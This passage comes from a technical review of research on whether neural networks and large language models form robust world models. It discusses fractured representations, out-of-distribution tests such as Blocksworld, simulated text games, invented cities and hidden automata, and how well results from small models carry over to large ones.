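The unified networks forgot substantially less than networks that had learned the function by ordinary training. Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage for Picbreeder networks in a test with images. However, too large a change in slope could still break the unified network, and Lehman and Stanley chose changes that fit the way it represents the function. Their result therefore doesn't show that unified networks are protected against forgetting in general.

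The test also measures entanglement more than fracture. A network that computed a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) would be fractured because it stores the slope twice, as a and b. But training on positive values would change only a, so the negative half would not drift at all. The fracture would instead prevent the new slope from carrying over to the negative half.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and they reward the first for activations that are easy to reconstruct. They do this to encourage regular patterns like those in Picbreeder. They tested the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a task where networks often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the added reward, the transformer reached 99 percent accuracy on new problems in about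 one twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, a standard method that keeps weights small.

The speedup suggests that more regular representations help a network generalize. But the transformer trained without the reward eventually learned to solve new problems too. Regularity in the activations is only a proxy for unified and factored representation. Sheppard and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future research.

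### Objections to the Picbreeder comparison

Picbreeder's users may have selected for the property that the weight changes measure. They chose among small mutations of a picture, so a network whose mutations looked like noise had little chance of producing popular descendants. Lehman and Stanley explain the orderly networks this way. Gradient descent only had to match one finished picture, and nothing in that task rewarded a mouth that could open. The comparison shows that two networks with the same output can differ enormously in how easily they change, but it doesn't show what gradient descent produces when the training data contain many variations, as text does.

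Kumar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call Picbreeder a toy domain and suggest that training on many different skulls might lead a network to discover that skulls are symmetrical. They also report that in earlier research the evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it aimed at a fixed picture without human guidance. This suggests that the difference between the Picbreeder networks and the trained ones comes from the open-ended search rather than from a defect peculiar to gradient descent.

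Later research on the same kind of network suggests that its structure also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. Fracture is therefore less inevitable than the skull suggests, though the study covers only simple layered networks, not transformers.

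### Looking for fracture in language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's hand. These cases fit the hypothesis, but a network with one shared mechanism could also fail in this way if it misread part of the request.

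They also argue that fracture may remain after the errors disappear, because the skull produced by the trained network looks perfect too. This is possible, but then a model's correct answers can't count against the hypothesis. A test has to examine the network's internals or how it changes with training. Their best internal evidence is the work on arithmetic and Othello, along with an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude adding 36 and 59. Claude relied partly on a rule that about 40 plus about 50 makes about 92. The correct answer is 95, so another part of the computation had to make the result exact.

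Some recent studies measure entanglement more directly. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues compared a language model's activations for different facts at one layer to predict which facts would change by accident when someone edited another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya found that moral value distorts how some language models represent grammatical correctness, relative to human judgments. Removing the activation direction for morality corrected the distortion.

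*Transformers learn factored representations* gives evidence on the other side. It tests transformers on artificial data with several hidden parts. A network could represent every combination of the parts together, or it could use a factored form, which gives each part its own set of directions. With ten parts of three states each, there are 59,049 combinations but only 30 separate states. The transformers learned the factored form when the parts were conditionally independent. This shows that ordinary training can lead a network to represent independent things separately, but not that a network uses one mechanism wherever a concept applies.

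None of these studies provides a general measure of fracture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) formally describes how two representations can produce the same observed behavior but respond differently to interventions. To turn this description into a score, researchers would have to decide which interventions matter and the right response to each.

That decision depends on which things ought to share a mechanism. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that one representation underlies a model's judgments. Such sharing could count as unity, but Cho and colleagues treat it as a fault when a moral judgment affects a grammatical one. Even the V-shaped function, y = |x|, has more than one unified description. Between −1 and 1, it is identical to one section of a repeating zigzag, and Lehman and Stanley point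 out that a network could reasonably learn either.

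## Unfamiliar situations, larger problems and new facts

According to the third premise, models that track the state poorly should fail when the task or the situation changes. The fine-tuning experiments on Othello and orbits changed the task, while other experiments change only the situation. In those, some models perform well and others fail badly, partly because "a new situation" can mean several different things.

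### Four kinds of change

A test is out of distribution if it uses kinds of cases that are absent or very rare in the training data. At least four kinds of change can make a test out of distribution, and even a correct world model can be expected to fail under at least one of them.

The mildest change is to test the language model on rarer states. A chess position after 20 random moves looks odd, but the same rules apply to it. A correct world model covers every state, so it should work equally well on rare ones.

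A larger problem is a harder case. The rules for stacking ten blocks are the same as for stacking five, but ten blocks can form many arrangements that five can't. A model could be right about every arrangement of five blocks and have no information about a sixth. It can handle more blocks only if it has learned the rules in a general form, such as "a block can move if nothing is on top of it". Most people would expect this of a good world model, so failure is a fair criticism, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong about five blocks.

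A new entity might be a city that the training data never mentioned. No model can know where the city is before learning something about it. Once the model has learned enough to work out the location, it should be able to answer any question that depends on that location.

The last kind of change is to the rules. If bishops start to move like knights, a correct model of chess will give wrong answers, but this failure isn't brittleness. Similarly, when a question stipulates different physics, a language model that falls back on familiar physics has failed to adopt the new rules, which reveals little about how well it grasps the old ones. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, however, counts falling back on familiar physics as brittleness.

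The cause of a failure can be hard to find even with the mildest change. The chess models of Balogh and Jelasity and of Karvonen did worse after random openings, which a correct world model should handle. But a faulty world model may not be the cause, because Karvonen's model was partly imitating weak players, and very long games can make such models fail whatever the position.

### Simulated households and shops

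Text games let researchers change the rooms and the players separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to replace the program that runs such a game. The models read the actions so far and write what happens next. The researchers trained them on games played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 40,000 each in ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments) and TextWorld (quests through a series of rooms), and 70,000 in WebShop, an imitation online shop.

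To see whether the simulators stay accurate over a whole game, the researchers had seven commercial language models play inside them. They then replayed the same actions in the real game and calculated

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when playing the real game directly.

A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen inside the simulator work about as well as actions chosen in the real game. The averages for the Qwen simulators were:

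| Test | Success in the real game | Success of replayed actions | Consistency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, standard test | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms with new layouts | 53.6% | 50.6% | 0.94 |
| ALFWorld, new types of room or layout | 56.6% | 54.6% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

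New rooms made almost no difference in ALFWorld. The prompt listed everything in the room, including the contents of closed cabinets, so the simulator only had to apply the general rules for opening, taking and cooling things to the listed objects. That is still what a correct world model should do with new entities, and a simulator that had memorized its training rooms would have failed. But the result concerns the simulator's text output, so it gives only indirect evidence about the activations.

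WebShop is harder because the simulator has to generate search results without complete information about the catalog. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o as the player rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of the shortfall for this player therefore came from missing facts rather than wrong rules about how the shop works.

Weaker players test the world model on rarer states. GPT-4o-mini often takes actions that have little to do with the goal, which leads to situations that GPT-4o rarely reached in the training games. Its ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.71 in TextWorld, compared with 0.90 and 0.98 for GPT-4o. In WebShop its ratio was only 0.16, but that figure is based on only a few games because GPT-4o-mini completes just 6 percent of the real shopping tasks.

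The researchers tried to fix this by training a SciWorld simulator on 1,000 games from each of four players instead of 4,000 games from GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Averaged over all four players outside the training data, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but most of that gain came from GPT-4o-mini. The main results instead divide the average success rates, and calculated that way, the ratio rose only from 0.90 to 0.91. More varied training games may well help, but this comparison is weak evidence that they do.

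### Blocksworld with more blocks

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table into a required stack, one block at a time. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google, to write complete plans for problems with three to five blocks, then tested it on problems with six to ten.

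They compared three training sets of equal size. One contained efficient plans from a conventional planning program, one contained random walks, and one contained random walks that never return to an earlier state. On new problems of familiar size, all three models reached the goal 97 to 100 percent of the time. The next table shows how they did with more blocks. Each cell gives the share of plans that reached the goal, then the share that contained no illegal action:

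| Training data | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks | 0%, 72% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 55% | 0%, 51% | 0%, 58% |
| Random walks without returns | 53%, 53% | 28%, 30% | 6%, 14% | 2%, 16% | 0%, 4% |
| Efficient plans | 59%, 64% | 31%, 40% | 14%, 23% | 6%, 16% | 6%, 10% |

Emami and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict from the models' activations whether a proposed next action was legal. On familiar sizes, the probes were nearly perfect in the middle and upper layers. With six to ten blocks, they remained good for all three models, including the one that never reached a goal. So the activations still encoded which actions were legal even when the plans failed.

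This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers probed only plans without illegal actions. When only 4 percent of plans are legal throughout, what the probes show about the activations in those plans may not apply to the rest. Emami and colleagues suggest probing the last legal step before an illegal one, which would be a better test.

Legality is only part of the state. Other probes detected perfectly whether the arm was empty, but they did badly at identifying which block was on top of which, even with three to five blocks. A planner needs this information to build a required stack. The data may explain part of the low score, since most pairs of blocks are not stacked on each other and the probe therefore has few positive examples. If the gap is real, these models resemble networks that group states by their legal next moves and represent the rest of the state less well.

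The study casts some doubt on the third premise. On familiar sizes, the researchers measured how often a model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. The model trained on random walks did so in 80 percent of test plans, the model trained on walks without returns in 36 percent, and the model trained on efficient plans in 9 percent. With more blocks, however, the random-walk model reached no goals, and the model trained on efficient plans reached the most. If poor knowledge of the rules had caused the failures with more blocks, the random-walk model should have done best.

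This score for recovering the rules did not predict which model would handle larger problems. But three models are too few to refute the premise, and the score penalizes a planner for giving low probability to legal but pointless actions. Emami and colleagues conclude that wider coverage of the states generally helps out of distribution. In their results, walks without returns did better than ordinary walks, which supports this conclusion, but efficient plans did at least as well as either.

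### Length limits and accumulated errors

A model with a sound world model could still fail on a larger problem, because larger problems need longer plans and each extra action adds a chance of error. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, a model that succeeds on 99 percent of plans of one length will succeed on 0.99³, or about 97 percent, of plans three times as long. The Blocksworld models' success rates fell to 59 percent or less with a single extra block. Errors at the old rate can't explain that drop, so each step must have become less reliable.

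The length of the plans could itself be the reason. The paper mainly describes random walks of two to five actions, although it mentions walks of up to 11 in another calculation. Moving a block takes two actions, so building a stack of six from blocks on the table takes ten. A model that had learned to stop after about five actions would write many legal plans but never finish a tall stack, which roughly matches the first row of the table. Researchers could test this guess with six-block problems that need only four actions.

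Emami and colleagues avoided this problem in one part of their study. They had also trained models to write out the full state after every action, but they didn't test these on more blocks, because the outputs would have been about 2.5 times as long as those in training, and the length alone could have caused a failure.

In the maze and taxi experiments, supplying part of the state directly helped both models. The same change would test whether poor tracking causes a planner's failures in Blocksworld. If the planner succeeds when it receives the correct arrangement of blocks after every action, its tracking was at fault. If it still fails, the fault probably lies in how it chooses actions. Without such a test, a collapse on larger problems doesn't show that poor tracking caused it.

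### A hundred new cities

Adding new entities tests whether a model uses its world model when it learns. If all of a network's abilities draw on one map, it should be able to learn a new city through one task and use it in the others. Park (2026) ran this test in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, using transformers trained on 5,075 real cities. The networks saw only the cities' code numbers and the answers to geometric questions, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769 for a distance. Other tasks were to find angles, compass directions or areas, or to determine whether two line segments cross.

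A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in its activations like a map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned copies of the network on 100,000 examples of a single task that included the new cities. He mixed in some of the original data to prevent forgetting.

The result depended on which task was used to teach the network the new cities. When it learned them through angles, it improved considerably on questions about them in all the other tasks, but when it learned them through distances, it could use them only for distances. This is surprising because, on a flat map, the distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line determine a location exactly.

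Park also fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks. He expected the improvement on a task i after training on tasks j and k to match that of the better teacher:

improvement on i from j and k = max(improvement from j, improvement from k).

All the pairs that did clearly worse than this included the distance task. So distance examples made it harder for the network to use the other examples. To see what had happened to the map, Park trained a probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to read the positions of the new Atlantis cities. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances. The cities' odd location did not cause these errors, because a network trained with Atlantis in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others.

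This failure doesn't fit the third premise well. The network had a good map of the original cities and used it for seven tasks, so poor tracking is an unlikely cause. The cause seems to be how training on distances changed the weights. Park suggests that the network stored the new cities in parts of the activations that the shared map doesn't use. A static examination of the map would not have revealed this.

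The finding is limited because the networks are small and only one of the seven tasks caused the problem. Park does not know why that task did. One clue is that networks trained only on distances arrange the cities quite differently from networks trained only on other tasks. Across pairs of tasks, such differences partly predicted how well new cities would carry over in the seven-task network. This is only a correlation, and it is puzzling because that network learned all the tasks together.

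### Facts that follow from other facts

Some facts are new to a model even though they follow from what it has already learned. For example, if a left turn leads from one view to another, a right turn leads back. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks could make such inferences in artificial worlds with 1,024 states. Each world obeys a law, such as that the actions L and R undo each other, but its transitions are otherwise random. The networks trained on about 95 percent of the transitions and had to discover the law from them. The remaining transitions followed from the law and the training transitions.

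In one form of training, the network sees every state along a path and predicts the next:

(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁) → s₂,

where each s is a state and each a is an action. Networks trained this way learned the training transitions perfectly but did no better than chance on the others, except in a trivial world where two actions had identical effects. This was true of transformers, recurrent networks and state-space networks. For transformers in the world where L and R undo each other, a larger network, a larger world or longer training didn't help.

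Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the intermediate states from the input:

(s₀, a₀, a₁) → s₂.

Average accuracy on the held-out transitions rose to 96 percent for three kinds of law: two actions undo each other, two actions give the same result in either order, or two actions together equal a third. If the intermediate state is shown, the network can look up each step as a separate fact. Otherwise it has to compute that state internally, in a form the next action can work on, which seems to push it toward treating an action as one operation that applies everywhere.

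The improvement has limits. No network learned the law that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Networks also did worse when one inference depended on another. Suppose actions F and R give the same result in either order, F leads from state 1 to 0, and R leads from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. Then F must lead from 3 to 2. If one of those premises is a held-out transition, the network has to infer it first. A transformer trained on paths of two actions got 95 percent of one-step inferences right, 49 percent of two-step inferences and 15 percent of three-step inferences. Training on paths of four actions raised two-step accuracy to 95 percent.

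The same change helped when Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people. One version of the training sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera," and the other left that person out. On held-out questions about grandparents, models scored 73 percent with the middle person left out and about 1 percent, on average across that version's tests, with the middle person named. Part of the gain may come from sentences that link Dana directly to Vera. In the artificial worlds, removing such links cut a transformer's accuracy from 92 to 50 percent. Neither version taught the models to infer children from parents, where one parent may have several children.

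The test measures whether a network has compressed its facts into rules. Mitchell's definition of a world model requires this, but the definition used by Vafa and colleagues does not. These failures don't show that a network is wrong about the transitions it has seen, since a complete table of those transitions would get every one right without containing any rules.

### Training on several tasks

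Hiding intermediate states can make a learned model sturdier, and so can training it on several tasks about the same world. A network that only has to predict distances can arrange the cities in many ways, but fewer arrangements work for distances, angles and areas at once. Training on more tasks should therefore push different networks toward the same map.

Park found good evidence for this. Networks trained on single tasks arranged the cities in very different ways. When networks were trained on two or three tasks, their middle and later layers resembled each other's much more, with an average similarity of about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, even between networks that had no task in common. Networks could not learn to judge whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they learned it easily alongside any other task. Park speculates that the other task supplies coordinates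 that the crossing task can use.

But similar maps are not necessarily robust, since the network that failed to integrate Atlantis through distances had trained on all seven tasks. With 1,000 games from each world, training one text simulator on several worlds usually improved its predictions, especially for TextWorld and WebShop, but made them worse for a collection of simulated software tools. These tests used the same worlds as the training, so they don't show how the combined simulator would handle an unfamiliar one.

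### Predicting the next internal state

The method of Teoh and colleagues changes what the network has to predict. Let hₜ be the network's final activations after t tokens, and xₜ₊₁ the next token. Ordinary training only asks the network to predict xₜ₊₁ from hₜ. Teoh and colleagues also train a function p so that

p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≈ hₜ₊₁,

and they require the predicted activations to give good predictions of later tokens.

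If this match were exact, hₜ would contain everything about the past that affects the model's later predictions. Applying p repeatedly would give the activations after any continuation without rereading the transcript. The two small Connect-4 boards then couldn't have identical final activations, because identical activations would lead to identical predictions from then on, and the boards eventually allow different moves.

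Requiring a model's activations to predict their successors does not guarantee compression, because two histories that lead to the same board could still have different activations that each meet the requirement. A compact summary is probably easier to predict, which would explain why Teoh and colleagues report better compression in practice. The gains they report in reasoning and planning support the idea that a better record of the state helps, but higher benchmark scores don't show that a model will still work after a particular change in the world.

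### Hiding irrelevant context

A network may also fail in a new situation because it relied on a clue that worked only in training. Such a clue can be simpler than the real rule. Suppose a network has to recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so memorizing them gives perfect accuracy in training but fails on 000111.

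Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tried to prevent shortcuts by limiting what the network can read. They trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network read the whole written calculation, or trace, at every step. The other opened a separate context for each subproblem, read only that, and passed back the answer. Both trained on the same calculations:

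| Length of the trace, relative to the training limit | Accuracy with the whole trace visible | Accuracy with only the current subproblem visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two networks perform equally well on traces of familiar length. On traces only 50 percent longer, the accuracy of the network that reads everything is close to the 10 percent it would get by guessing a digit. But as with Blocksworld, the cause of the failure is unclear. Subproblems stay short even when the whole calculation is long, so the other network mostly reads contexts of familiar length. The network that reads everything may have failed because it can't handle long inputs, rather than because it learned a shortcut.

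Yang and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the training data. In one training set, the result of a deeply nested step always equaled the final answer, but in the test it did not. The network that read the whole trace scored 100 percent on familiar data and 7 percent in the test, where 92.7 percent of its answers matched the misleading value. The network with isolated contexts scored 87.3 percent on the same test. Across six such shortcuts, the first network's test accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 14.7 percent and the second's from 86.0 to 99.7 percent. This experiment identifies the cause much better than the length test does, although natural training data rarely contain a shortcut that always works.

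The paper also gives a formal reason to expect this. Suppose a learner always picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. Let f be the rule it picks when it can read the whole trace, and g the shortest fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. If

length of f < length of g,

then for at least one subproblem from the training data, f gives the right answer inside the original trace and a different answer when the same subproblem appears alone. Real training only roughly favors short rules, so the theorem explains the danger rather than predicting how often it occurs. It does describe a case in which the third premise holds, since a network that copies a nearby number instead of computing the result will fail when that number changes.

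Isolation protects a network only if someone knows in advance which context is irrelevant. In nested arithmetic the brackets show this, but in ordinary text a detail many pages back may matter. The two-position limit in the orbit experiments depended on the same kind of prior knowledge.

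## Whether results from small test models hold for large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks that learned a single game, city or artificial world. The case for brittleness therefore also depends on its fourth premise, that what holds in these small models also holds in large language models. Researchers can seldom repeat the small-model experiments on a large model, so they usually give it a small puzzle and look for the same kind of failure. They have found many failures, but mostly in older models, and the best systems have since become much better at working out unfamiliar environments.

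### How large models differ

A taxi model is trained only on lists of turns, whereas a large language model is trained on directions, novels, restaurant reviews and crime reports that describe Manhattan, and it has to use that text for many tasks. Park's experiments suggest that such variety helps, because training networks on several tasks pushed them toward similar maps of the world. But people mostly write about sensible routes and good chess moves, and the taxi and Othello models trained on such data were the fragile ones.

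Size matters less than the words "small" and "large" suggest. The two biggest taxi models use 1.5 billion parameters for one city, while a general-purpose model has to use its parameters for many subjects. A large model's activations have more dimensions, but they also have to represent far more features. It is unclear whether scale reduces or worsens the overlap between features, which contributed to the taxi model's errors.

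A small test model has to hold the state in its activations or recompute it from the transcript. A reasoning model can also write the state down and reread it later. An agent (a language model that acts by calling tools) can keep the state in a file or write a program that computes it. In these cases, a good answer may depend little on any world model inside the network.

The biggest obstacle to testing whether these results hold for large language models is the lack of a known true state. A short program can compute the Othello board after any sequence of moves, so an experimenter can check a probe's output against it, but no program can do this for office politics or the plot of a novel. The companies that sell the strongest models also usually keep the activations private. Researchers therefore tend to describe a small closed world in a prompt and judge the model's answers. This tests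 whether a model can represent a new world from a description, and it is weaker evidence about the worlds the model learned in pretraining.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) is a rare attempt to apply a small-model test to a language model. It presents a hidden automaton to a model with 3 billion parameters as a series of tool calls and replies in ordinary language, then uses a linear probe to read the automaton's state from the model's activations. When the model had no training on the task, the probe scored 61 percent on an automaton with five states (chance is 20 percent) and 75 percent on one with two states (chance is 50 percent). Both scores are about halfway between chance and perfect, so the activations encode the state only in part. When the researchers trained a model by reward, it learned the local part of the task but not the running count that the state depends on, at least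 within their training budget. They call the experiment preliminary, and 3 billion parameters is small for a language model today.

### Three people in three seats

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues included one experiment on large language models, in which three people sit in three seats and the model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". A state is the set of seating orders that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is sitting in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because each leaves only the orders BAC and CAB.

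To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each model enough statements to determine the full seating arrangement and asked it to solve the puzzle. For the compression test, they sampled 100 states and wrote two different lists of statements leading to each one. After each list, they asked the model whether each of five further statements was possible. A model failed on a state if its answers after the two lists differed for any of the five. The distinction test used lists that led to different states and checked whether the model accepted a statement after one list and rejected it after the other, as the rules require.

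| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

(The paper's text puts the highest compression score at no more than 40 percent, and its appendix at no more than 0.35. Both conflict with the 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B in the table.)

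GPT-4's perfect accuracy and its compression score of 0.21 measure different things. A fully specified puzzle has only one answer, but in the other tests several seatings may still be possible, and the model has to take all of them into account.

The compression test is as strict here as it was for the taxi models. If the model gives matching verdicts on each new statement with probability v, and the five statements are independent, its score is v⁵, so a score of 0.21 means v is about 0.73. Two verdicts that are each wrong with probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so GPT-4 could get this score with p at about 0.16, or one wrong verdict in six. The distinction score requires two correct verdicts, so 0.56 corresponds to an error rate of about one in four. These are poor results for a puzzle with only six possible seatings, but we can't tell from these scores whether the model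 makes random errors on about a fifth of its judgments or has no idea which lists are equivalent.

The models also reasoned step by step before every answer, and this written reasoning could have corrected some errors or introduced others. The low scores therefore don't isolate a weakness in the activations.

The table's evidence about scale is mixed. The larger Llama-3 model has a much better distinction score than the smaller one, but its compression score is hardly higher. The larger Qwen model has more than double the compression score of the smaller one, but about the same distinction score. All eight models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones. A current reasoning model would probably do much better, because it could list the six seatings and cross out the impossible ones, but that is a guess.

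### Pulleys described in code

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test from research on how people picture machines. The mechanical advantage of a rope-and-pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. For example, a mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force. The advantage depends on how the parts connect, so nobody can reliably work it out from a parts list. The researchers gave the models each system only as source code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams.

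In the first experiment, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems, with true values from 1 to 5. Some had extra pulleys that only changed the rope's direction. In the second, each model compared a working system with one that had the same parts in random places. In the third, the system that didn't work looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight.

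| Model | Exact mechanical advantage | Working or jumbled system | Working or connected but useless system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.7% | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 80.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with vision | 23.1% | 79.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 71.3% | 55.3% |

In the first experiment, the models' exact answers were barely more accurate than answering "2" every time, which would be right 20 percent of the time. Their estimates did tend to rise with the true mechanical advantage, most clearly for GPT-4o. The estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys, and the models correctly ignored the ceiling height, the rope's thickness and loose parts that didn't belong to any system. Once the researchers accounted for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true mechanical advantage. Robertson and Wolff conclude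 that the models counted pulleys, a heuristic that works fairly well because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage.

The models clearly distinguished jumbled systems from working ones. Claude's score of 92 percent is slightly inflated because the working system was on the right in 110 of its 150 trials. The published figures imply that it got 108 of those right, but only 30 of the 40 with the working system on the left. It still did far better than chance on both sides.

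The explanations were much worse than the answers. GPT-4, for example, correctly picked a working system but wrote that it had more pulleys, when both had three. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models drew on some representation of the layout that their written explanations didn't reflect.

In the third experiment, average accuracy was 50.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 55.3 percent, but this looks like chance, because its accuracy on a pair in one left-right order did not predict its accuracy on the same pair in the other order. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. The researchers counted "both are equal" as a wrong answer, so 50 percent is an imperfect baseline, but there is no sign that either model detected that no force reached the weight.

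The models could tell relevant parts from irrelevant ones and an orderly layout from a random one, but they couldn't tell a working layout from one that only looks as if it works. Their world model may contain the parts and their rough arrangement but not the connections that matter. They may also have relied on a few shallow cues, such as irregular coordinates in the jumbled code. Or they may have understood pulleys reasonably well but been unable to reconstruct a drawing from its code, which many people would also find hard. Testing them on written descriptions of which rope runs over which pulley would help to separate these explanations. The newest model in the study is GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

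### One fact behind several questions

Large models also answer from knowledge they acquired in pretraining, and their mistakes can show how they store it. A mistake shared by two answers reveals more than two correct answers would, because separate memories of the same fact will agree if both are right. If a model keeps one record of a mountain's height and the record is 500 meters too high, it should overstate the height when asked directly and also rank the mountain too high in a list ordered by height.

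Wolfram and Schein (2025) found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they reworded a question or asked it in another language. But its answers often conflicted when substantially different prompts required the same underlying information. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's answers may not come from a single universal world model.

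The first finding is evidence against the crudest account of language models, in which answers depend on the exact words of the question. The second resembles what happens when a model uses a state for one task but doesn't reuse it for another.

But conflicting answers can also come from faulty reasoning. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) examined individual contradictions and found several causes. Sometimes a model gave different dates for the same event, which suggests that it has no single record of the date. In other cases, a model asked how A relates to B worked out how B relates to A, then failed to reverse the relation in its final answer. Models also made mistakes in calculations with negative numbers. A model with one consistent map of the facts could still make these reasoning errors, and they would be more common on questions that need more steps.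 To tell the causes apart in GPT-4o, researchers would have to check whether the conflicts persist when every question needs the same amount of reasoning.

Mathematics allows a closer look, because the true structure is known and some models' activations can be inspected. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues (2025) studied operations such as addition and multiplication, which take two elements of a set and give a third. They tested whether the model captured the geometry of the set, simple properties of the numbers and algebraic properties of the operation, such as the fact that a + b always equals b + a. They did not consider whether the model's answer was correct.

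The models stored a lot of information, such as which numbers divide a and b in the product a × b, and in one case the researchers could reconstruct a patch of the two-dimensional plane. But the representations tended to be local and not very robust. These findings are better evidence for the fourth premise than the puzzles are, because they concern representations that large models learned in pretraining rather than answers about a world in a prompt. They also fit Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's suspicion that general-purpose systems have only local world models. A local model can work well within its own region, but it becomes brittle when a task goes outside that region and nothing marks the boundary.

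### Finding the rules of a hidden automaton

A newer test requires the model to discover the world for itself. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) hid a finite automaton from an agent. The agent could ask whether the automaton accepted a particular word, or propose a complete automaton and check whether it was correct. If the proposal was wrong, the agent received a word that the two automata classified differently. In this test, adding a letter to a rejected word can produce an accepted one, whereas later moves can't make a chess game legal after an illegal move.

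One easy automaton accepts every word that contains at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, identified it on its third proposal. Its first proposal was an automaton that accepts nothing, and the feedback showed that the target accepts "bba". Its second was one that accepts everything, and the feedback showed that the target rejects "aaa".

Computer scientists have long had algorithms for this problem, including L* and TTT, which served as the baseline. Across 480 runs with six language models, success depended heavily on the number of states and on whether the model reasoned in writing before it acted:

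| System | Success with 4–5 states | Success with 8–9 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L* and TTT | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 85% | 25% at most |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning at some steps) | 15% | 25% at most |
| GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B (no reasoning) | 0% | 0% |

Menaged and colleagues sorted the failures by giving the evidence each agent had gathered to three standard programs that infer automata from fixed data. If none of them could find the automaton, the agent had asked the wrong questions. If at least one could, the agent had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. All six models failed in both ways, but the weaker ones mostly failed by asking the wrong questions.

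The agents also asked questions whose answers already followed from earlier replies, and they did so more often as the interaction went on. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wasted about a fifth of its questions this way, although all the evidence was still in its context. The open-weight models that Lepori and colleagues tested on grids of words had similar trouble using information in their prompts.

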